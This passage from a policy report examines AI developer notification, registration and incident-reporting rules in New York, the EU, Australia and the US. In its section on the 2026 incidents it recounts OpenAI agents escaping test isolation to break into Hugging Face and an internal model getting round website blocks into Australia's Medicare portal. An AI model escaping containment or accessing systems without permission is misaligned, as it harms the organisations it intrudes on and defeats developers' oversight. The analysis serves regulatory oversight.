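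That November, the *Guardian* reported that no department had published a record since doing so became compulsory. A batch followed in December, so press attention seems to have prompted more filings in a month than the policy had in most of a year. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The National Audit Office had found 32 of 87 government bodies already using AI in autumn 2023, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the standard leaves out many tools that only staff use and one body may have several tools.

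An executive order of December 2020 required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, with exceptions for defence and national security. The US produced more lists than the UK, but they were often incomplete. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had supplied all the required information for every use. Others had left out details such as how far a project had progressed, and two had listed things that were not AI. The federal inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 uses. Agencies were adopting AI quickly, but the White House had also tightened its instructions, so the increase was not due to adoption alone.

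New York City likewise relies on its agencies to report their own tools, a practice state auditors criticised in 2026. A city spokesman replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The record could reflect better reporting, or only that the city had bought more software.

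Few of these agencies had much to gain from hiding a chatbot, so neglect and confusion probably explain most of the gaps. Frontier developers have lawyers and compliance staff, and New York asks much less of them, so they should rarely file late for those reasons. When a developer has a motive to delay, the start of the deadline matters a lot. New York's 72-hour limit for incident reports starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a developer could gain weeks by postponing its formal conclusion.

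An incomplete filing can be harder to spot than a late one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's hiring rules let an employer leave certain historical data, such as particular periods, out of a bias audit as long as it discloses the choice. An employer could leave out the year in which its tool performed worst and still publish an audit with every required number, and only a careful reader would ask why that year was missing.

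New York's confidential risk summaries have a similar loophole, because a developer that assessed nothing would have nothing to send. The act partly closes it by requiring each large developer to follow a safety framework that covers internal use. A developer that skips a quarterly assessment required by its framework commits a violation, but officials will struggle to prove one if the framework only requires assessments "as appropriate". DIGIT could reduce the problem by objecting to such phrases when the frameworks first appear, as medical editors did with "investigational drug".

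### False and misleading reports

A report can give a wrong impression even if none of its numbers are invented. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That month it also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the report had understated the acceleration. This finding does not imply that Anthropic meant to mislead, because how much AI speeds up research is hard to measure and a company has many defensible ways to describe it. But a company under pressure to look safe will tend to choose the more reassuring descriptions, and someone who read only the August report could not have corrected for that.

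METR could check the report because Anthropic gave it access to internal data. An official who had only the August report could only have accepted it or distrusted it on general grounds. The episode is good evidence that outside checks find things that self-reporting misses. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because a developer with more to hide would be less likely to give METR that access.

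New York's law forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is sensible, because without it developers would say as little as possible, but it would protect many understatements like the one METR found. To overcome the exception, the state would need evidence of what the company knew at the time, such as internal messages or test results.

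The disclosure statement has no such exception, so a developer that files false information about its owners or offices can face a small penalty even for an honest mistake.

### The price of not filing

Under section 1428, after notice and a hearing, DIGIT may charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, or 0.073% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the duty to file begins.

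The attorney general can seek much more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), these penalties apply when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the act requires
- makes a forbidden false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
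- fails to follow its own safety framework

It is unclear whether a missing disclosure statement falls under the first item. The state could argue that a developer "transmits" a statement when it files one, and that section 1428 describes its own penalty as additional to any other. A developer would reply that the legislature set a specific penalty for failing to register and did not intend a second one a thousand times as large. The answer matters because the daily penalties would take nearly three years to reach $1 million.

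The EU can impose much larger fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher. Stan adds that the Commission can fine a company merely for refusing an information request. The table compares the maximum penalties for a company that has just reached New York's revenue threshold and for Orrin, which earned $3 billion.

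| Failure | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: no disclosure statement for a year, or false information left uncorrected for a year | $365,000 | 0.073% | 0.012% |
| New York: first violation in a case brought by the attorney general | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.033% |
| New York: each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| EU: breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or refusal to answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

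For Orrin, 3% is $90 million, almost 250 times what New York could charge it for staying off the register for a year. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum fine, and a small breach would presumably bring a much smaller one. Even so, a finance director could treat New York's daily penalty as a minor expense, but not the EU's maximum.

New York charges developers for running the office, which gives them another reason not to file. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and ten developers split the cost equally, at $500,000 each. A developer that stays off the register for a year saves $500,000 if officials don't find it. If they do, it pays the $500,000 plus $365,000 in penalties. On money alone, staying off would be worthwhile if the chance of being found were below about 58%. If the attorney general could add $1 million to the penalties, that threshold would fall to about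 27%.

A prominent laboratory is unlikely to make this calculation. Its customers and investors would notice its absence from a published list, and it would risk a lawsuit to save a trivial sum. A less visible company might, particularly if its lawyers could credibly argue that it was exempt. The act would be stronger if the daily penalty rose with revenue. At 0.01% of annual revenue a day, a $500 million company would owe $50,000 a day, or $1 million after 20 days.

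Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general can seek the act's penalties only against large developers. The act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but would not face the act's penalties. The state would have to rely on another law, such as its general ban on business fraud.

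### Gatekeepers

A penalty works only after officials have found a violation, but a gatekeeper can make a firm file without any investigation by refusing to deal with the firm until it does. Medical journals got trials registered this way, and Europe's "no data, no market" rule gives buyers of chemicals a similar reason to insist on registration.

Hadfield and colleagues proposed requiring buyers to check that a developer has registered, but none of the AI laws in force described so far does this. New York is well placed to try it, because DIGIT belongs to the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department could ask those firms to confirm that a frontier model's developer is on the published list when they buy services built on the model. This would add little work, since banks already check their suppliers. Few AI companies would want to lose banks and insurers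 as customers.

But the bank would soon run into null compliance, because a developer missing from the list might have broken the law or might have earned only $300 million and so been exempt. The list also names companies rather than models, so the bank could not use it to check a particular model. The EU's list of models with systemic risk would be better for that, but it omits models that have won an exemption. In both places a gatekeeper needs proof of exemption, which a short exemption statement would provide.

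Buyers have no influence over a model that its developer never sells, so suppliers would have to be the gatekeepers. A cloud company could ask any customer renting more than 10,000 advanced chips for either a registration number or a statement of why it did not need one. A developer with its own data centres would not need a cloud company, but it would still have to buy chips. Chip makers already screen some customers for export controls and could make the same request. They would resist losing a large order over a form, so a government would probably have to require them to ask.

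### Employees

A developer's employees are the people most likely to know that a declaration is missing or false. An engineer on a training run knows roughly how many chips it used and for how long, and can tell whether the company's practices resemble its published safety framework. Employees can also reveal an internal model that no customer or outside auditor has seen.

In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure portal, which accepts anonymous reports, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has also opened a whistleblower channel, a tool for complaints, and another tool for companies that build products on someone else's model.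 These companies will notice if the model behaves differently from its documentation, and they risk less by reporting it than an employee does.

Anonymity protects an employee less when few people could have made the report. If six people knew the total compute of an unannounced training run, the company would have a short list of suspects. Unlike California's SB 53, the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so an employee in New York would depend on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. An employee might also not realise that the company had failed to file. The published register would help, since anyone at the company could see that its name was missing.

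Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT. The office must review reports from developers, but the act says only that it "may" review those from the public. A busy office could therefore skip the reports most likely to contradict a developer's account.

### Auditors

An auditor who can see the evidence can test whether a declaration is true. The hiring law did not specify how auditors would get access to an employer's algorithm or what evidence they should collect, and *Auditing Work* describes auditors who had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. State officials also found 17 potential problems in 32 published audits, which suggests that audits need to be checked by someone the audited firm does not pay.

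Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state officials in September 2026 to speed up a system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Both states could learn from the hiring law by specifying what an auditor may inspect. For a frontier developer, that should include training logs, test results and records of how staff use the model internally. METR's work with Anthropic shows that a company can open such records to an outsider and still protect its secrets, though Anthropic's redactions prevented other readers from checking the conclusions.

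An audit duty misses the same companies as a register does, because a company that thinks the law does not cover it will not hire an auditor.

### Official questions

The authority can also ask firms for information. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, thought the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have prepared, including by checking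 whether their models pose systemic risk.

The AI Office can resolve null compliance by asking a company directly whether it has trained a model above 10^25 operations. A company that says nothing may be exempt, mistaken or evasive, but once asked, it has to say yes, say no or refuse. The Commission can fine it for refusing, and a false "no" is much riskier than silence because the company can no longer claim to have overlooked the rule. The office can also ask about things that Article 52's notice leaves out, such as test results and safeguards, so in that respect the notice is mainly useful for showing the office which companies to question.

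*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

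A company's answers to such questions are still its own account. That month, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example on computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market.

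The signatories favour strict regulation, but their description of the problem is hard to dispute. The AI Office could check one of their two examples, test results, by rerunning the tests on the released model, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. Checking the other, computing power, requires records from the developer, its cloud provider or its chips.

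### Who will do the checking in New York?

In New York, DIGIT imposes the daily penalties and the attorney general brings the larger cases. DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to the attorney general, and must consider doing so.

Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the registration portal opened. The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to Spangler. He seems a good choice for an office that will mostly handle filings, but DIGIT will also need people who can read a summary of catastrophic risk and judge whether the tests behind it were any good. Developers pay for the office, so money should not be the main obstacle, but hiring may be, because they compete for the same specialists.

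The attorney general's side started later still. On 17 November, James announced a new AI enforcement unit, with Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, as its incoming head. EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way at the time. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, but StateScoop lists much other work for it, including laws on chatbots and suicide, chatbot features for children, and intimate images altered with AI. The unit could easily put off dealing with a frontier developer's missing form, which will produce no complaints from identifiable victims, because these other subjects will produce them every week.

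The first check on the register needs hardly any staff. On 2 January DIGIT could compare its list of registered developers with a public list of very large models, such as Epoch AI's, and write to every company on the public list that has not registered. This would probably take a few dozen letters at most, which one person could send in a week. The sections on registration and penalties do not expressly let DIGIT demand an answer from a company that has not filed, though the attorney general can issue subpoenas when she investigates.

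## What would a register have told regulators about the AI incidents of 2026?

AI agents run by OpenAI got into an Australian government website in June 2026 and the computers of the AI company Hugging Face in July, both without permission. New York's register and incident-reporting rules had not yet taken effect, but enough is known about who learned what, and when, to judge how much such rules would have helped.

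### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online library where developers share AI models and datasets. In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, with the safeguards that would normally block such activity turned off. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released, according to Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. They had been online for some time before anyone noticed, according to Ingram, in *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*

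Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in a blog post on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (Fortune, 2026). Two days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would appear, according to a second Fortune article (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details for others to study.

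European officials apparently had no private warning. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act as a rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). But the office could not fine a developer or demand documents until 2 August.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

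The Australian incident began when OpenAI's researchers asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. When websites blocked its requests, the model got around the blocks and into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese explained in *Press conference* (2026). It accessed public and non-public files, but the government has found no sign that it reached anyone's personal details. The model also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*.

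The table combines Albanese's account with Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Dates are in Australian time.

| Date | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past agent runs | 54 |
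| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email, about a "security vulnerability", to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours. On its *Report a cyber security system risk* page, Services Australia tells people not to use the page for cyber-attacks and directs them to a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. Staff therefore first checked whether the vulnerability was real, and escalated the matter only once they had confirmed it.

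It took 92 days for the prime minister's office to learn of the intrusion. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and the government took another nine to tell the prime minister's office.

### Applying the four duties

A government could require AI developers to give it four kinds of notice: an entry in a register of developers, a notice for each model, a regular summary of risks from internal use, and a report of each serious incident. The table shows what officials might have learned from each about the two events.

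| Duty | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of developers | OpenAI's legal identity, owners and contacts | Nothing | Whom to call |
| Notice for each model | That a model existed, if the rule covered unreleased ones | Nothing | Which models took part, if incident reports used the registered names |
| Summary of internal risks | Possibly the July tests; probably nothing about the June research task | Nothing | An account in a later summary, if OpenAI assessed the risk as potentially catastrophic |
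| Incident report | Nothing | Nothing, unless OpenAI noticed in time | The date and a short description, if the incident qualified |

A register of developers would have added little, because every government involved already knew who OpenAI was. Albanese spoke directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman. But OpenAI's warning went to the wrong inbox. Registration could help indirectly, because a company that files with an authority knows where to send an urgent message. New York's law also requires DIGIT to set up a channel for incident reports. A similar channel in Canberra might have saved most of the nine days the government lost, but not the 83 days before OpenAI wrote.

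A notice for each model could have told officials more. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" model as the ones involved in July. The EU's notice might have covered Sol, but probably not the stronger model, which OpenAI had no plans to sell. The abandoned US rule on training compute could have covered both. If officials had known about the stronger model, they could have asked before July how OpenAI kept it isolated during tests.

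Model names would also have helped officials connect the two incidents. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the Australian review describe the June agent only as a "non-public OpenAI model", and it is unclear whether the same model took part in the July incident. If officials had known in late July which models attacked Hugging Face, they could have asked OpenAI where else it had used them. The Medicare intrusion was five weeks old by then, and Australia had not heard of it.

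Declared test scores would have been a poor guide to what the agents did. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* argued that a single score cannot capture a danger that develops over a sequence of actions, and that an agent may behave very differently if its tools, access or safeguards change. Officials would have learned little about agents running without safeguards from a score measured with them on.

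### What might the risk summaries have contained?

The summary of internal risks is the most likely of the four to have given officials a useful warning. California's SB 53 already required large developers to send such summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Like New York's act, SB 53 covers models that a developer uses only internally, as the law firm Mintz (2026) notes. The office should therefore have been receiving summaries from OpenAI before the July tests. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether any mentioned the tests.

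Suppose the second-quarter summary had stated that OpenAI would test its agents' hacking skills without safeguards and rely on isolation to contain them. An official could have asked who had checked the isolation and how quickly OpenAI would notice an agent that got out. Those questions might have prompted OpenAI to review its precautions. But neither state's law would have let the official delay the test until the company gave good answers.

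OpenAI might also have left the tests out. Both laws require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from "internal use", a term that New York's act does not define. A developer could argue that testing a model counts as development rather than use. The June task is more clearly internal use, but few developers would assess the catastrophic risk of looking up spending figures.

The summaries would have been poorly timed for the Medicare incident. One sent at the end of June would have left it out, because OpenAI apparently did not know about it yet. The next, at the end of September, would have arrived after Albanese's press conference.

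### Would OpenAI have had to report the incidents?

The act published by the New York State Senate defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
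- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour

Neither incident is known to have injured anyone, which rules out the first and third categories, even though "loss of control" describes the July break-in well. The second category also fits poorly. The act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the dangers, but a risk counts as catastrophic only above fifty casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a fall in a company's share price does not count towards the damage. The more natural reading is that the actual harm must reach that threshold, though the state could argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised on a small scale.

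Only the deception category could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in. The agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not intended and then escaped the isolation it had set up, so the state could say that they had subverted OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that they had exploited a gap without deceiving anyone. This reply is somewhat convincing, because the act requires "deceptive techniques", and an unnoticed action is not necessarily deceptive. OpenAI could also point out that it had designed the test to elicit hacking, but this is less convincing, because testing hacking skill does not show whether agents will evade the company running the test.

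The Medicare incident probably falls outside all four categories. According to the public account, the agent got around blocks on other organisations' websites, whereas the act requires deception "against the frontier developer". New York might therefore have required a report of one of these intrusions but not the other. A high threshold is defensible because a small office could not examine every malfunction, but the office would surely want to know when an AI agent enters a government's computers without permission, even if it does little damage.

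California uses the same four categories but gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, compared with New York's 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach.

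| Rule | Time allowed | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Arguable | Probably not reportable |
| California, in force since January 2026 | 15 days | Arguable | Probably not reportable |
| EU act and code of practice | Without undue delay; five days under the code for a serious breach | Probably reportable if a model on the European market took part | Doubtful, because the model was not public |

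Even a deadline that clearly applied might not have satisfied Benifei. If OpenAI had realised on 16 July that its agents were responsible, a report would have been due by 19 July under New York's rule, 21 July under the EU code and 31 July under California's rule. OpenAI published its blog post on 21 July, so a report to the Commission could have met the EU deadline and still arrived on the same day as the public announcement.

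A deadline would have made more difference in Australia. A 72-hour limit counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent its email. But a report under New York's act would have gone to DIGIT, which would then have had to decide whether to tell Australia. The act does not require a developer to warn the organisation its model has broken into.

New York's report could also lack detail. The form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that later learns more "may" file an amended report but does not have to, even though a report written within 72 hours will often be incomplete or wrong. DIGIT could fix this by regulation, since the act lists information after an incident among the extra reports DIGIT may consider. It might use the same power to require reports of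 less serious intrusions, though a developer could object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition.

Australia may set a lower threshold for reporting. One of the 18 recommendations in a November government review is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety problems, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Both 2026 incidents would fit that description even if nobody was hurt. Another recommendation suggests protecting companies that disclose near misses, much as existing rules limit how the government may use what a company reports about a cyber incident. This protection should make companies more willing to admit small failures, but it could also make those failures harder to punish.

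The government has accepted the recommendations and plans to legislate six duties, including rapid notice of incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. It has not yet settled the thresholds. Bot Mutiny notes that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws.

None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI discover the June intrusion sooner. It found the intrusion by searching records of what its security team called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". To find such incidents sooner, a developer has to monitor its agents while they work. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, described new internal measures against rogue agents to an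 Australian parliamentary committee in October. A government that wanted to make real-time monitoring compulsory would need a safety standard, because a duty to notify covers only what the developer already knows.

### What is a known contact worth?

Supporters of notification can fairly reply that a phone number for each developer and a duty on developers to answer are worth having even if they would not have prevented either incident. For five days in July, the public knew that someone had attacked Hugging Face but not that OpenAI's agents had done it. A register cannot identify an intruder, but an official with contacts at ten developers could have asked them all on 16 July whether their agents were involved. This would have taken an afternoon and given each company a reason to search its logs immediately.

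The benefit depends on the company having to answer. New York's registered contact must receive official inquiries, but section 1428 does not require the developer to reply. An official with the Commission's power to fine a company for refusing to answer could have accepted "we are still investigating" on 23 July and set a date for a fuller answer, instead of waiting for a technical report with no deadline.

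It also helps to know which company is legally responsible for a model. The Australian review asked officials to explore a criminal offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. A prosecutor would first have to prove which company had developed the model. OpenAI admitted responsibility in both cases, but a less cooperative group might say that the model belonged to one subsidiary and the agents to another. A register entry linking the model to a company would make that defence harder to sustain. New York's register would not contain such an entry because it lists no models.

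### Sharing reports between states

Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential safety reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. He argues that DIGIT, which is part of a financial regulator, could do this without new legislation. The RAISE Act supports his argument by letting DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act directs DIGIT to consider how severe the incident was, whether the risk continues and whether agencies need to coordinate.

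States considering their own frontier AI laws would have the most to gain from shared incident reports. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that resemble the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state without such a law could learn of an incident from New York, and states that receive their own reports could check whether a developer had told each of them the same thing. Without sharing, most officials would have to wait for DIGIT's annual report, which will first appear in 2028 and contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents.

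But DIGIT can share only what it receives, and it would probably have received nothing about the Medicare portal. Shared reports may also be hard to keep confidential. New York exempts them from its own freedom of information law but cannot exempt them from another state's, so the states would need to agree on protections before DIGIT shared any. Every additional recipient also gives hackers another place to look for descriptions of dangerous models.

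A platform for US states would not have reached the government that most needed a warning in 2026. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international and likely to recur. The phrase "other governmental entities" seems broad enough to include foreign governments. DIGIT could agree now with the Australian government and the EU on where to send urgent reports, so that the next one does not go to an inbox for public tips.

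## Does a duty to notify last, or does it become licensing or fade away?

The incidents of 2026 prompted lawmakers in Australia, New York and Washington to propose stricter rules for AI developers. Supporters of notification expect this kind of growth, and call notice a floor partly because later rules can build on it. Opponents of regulation expect it too, and fear that a government that starts by requiring notice will end up requiring approval. Advocates of licensing worry instead that lawmakers will feel a register is enough. Governments have expanded some older notification rules, left others alone and scrapped a few.

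### How filing became review in China

In March 2022 China began requiring companies to file details of the recommendation algorithms behind services such as news feeds and video apps, if those services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A company had to file within ten working days after launch. The filing described the algorithm's type and use and included a self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, then had 30 working days to issue a filing number if the paperwork was complete. This was a notification rule, because the service was already running when the company filed.

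China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, look like an extension of that rule. They require providers of influential public services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The text of that requirement does not mention approval, but in practice providers have to wait for it. A company applies through the provincial branch of the CAC, submitting its assessment, details of its training data, and lists of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials test the model, and the national office makes the final decision. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after officials had cleared it. The process works as a licence, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record and is often translated as "registration".

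A technical standard issued in February 2024 required at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of 1,000 test questions to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of questions from a forbidden list and no more than 5% from a permitted list. Forbidden content included incitement to subvert state power, so the review is partly political censorship.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. A company that builds an application on a model the CAC has already cleared only has to register the application with local officials, and 105 applications were registered this way in 2024. China therefore ended up with a simpler registration rule alongside its approval rule.

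This is the clearest case of notice turning into approval for AI, but it is weak evidence that the same would happen elsewhere. The CAC already controlled online content, and since 2018 it had required influential online services to assess their security before launch. Algorithm filing gave the CAC forms and experience it could reuse, but the agency's power to keep a service offline came from older laws. A regulator with that much power can turn notice into approval without new legislation, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency had to wait for Congress to amend the chemicals law in 2016.

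### Washington reached approval without a register

The US federal government moved towards approving AI models in 2026 without a compulsory notification rule to build on. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told the National Security Agency to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". It also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

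Some officials had publicly likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. But under section 3(c) of the signed order, the section cannot be read to authorise any compulsory licence or clearance before a model's release.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block foreign users alone at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to press reports, a US company had warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone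 using this workaround could have used the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent similar private letters about exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as controlled technology. Three Commerce advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, held that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

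On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic's duty to report therefore came after the licence requirement, as a condition of removing it.

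OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to start this way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The wider launch came only after the administration gave it the "green light", as Axios reported on 8 July.

### Is the federal system a licence?

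In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps add up to licensing. He accepts that no single step does, but argues that together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement to a government request was hardly voluntary.

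Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that Trump acted in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress, which would let a president favour a company he had invested in or punish one he disliked. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override.

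The administration maintains that its programme is voluntary and that section 3(c) rules out a licence. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls, he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. On that account, the letter was an export decision about foreign military intelligence, separate from any review of new models. In September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

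Conner's claim that the letter is a "stark contradiction" of the June order goes too far legally, because section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under that section, and Commerce relied on export law. But "de facto licensing" seems about right as a description of how companies had to behave in June and July. Anthropic needed a licence for eighteen days. OpenAI could lawfully have ignored the request, but it would have risked receiving a similar letter. In one respect this was harsher than ordinary licensing, because the companies could not read the standard they had to meet, as applicants for a normal licence can.

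It is now harder to tell how the system works. The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October the framework was still unpublished and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. A published notice requirement, even a burdensome one, at least applies equally to newcomers and OpenAI.

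The administration has since added an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed it in September (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

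- by 31 December, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls
- by 31 January, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline. None of the listed steps requires a company to send the government a report.

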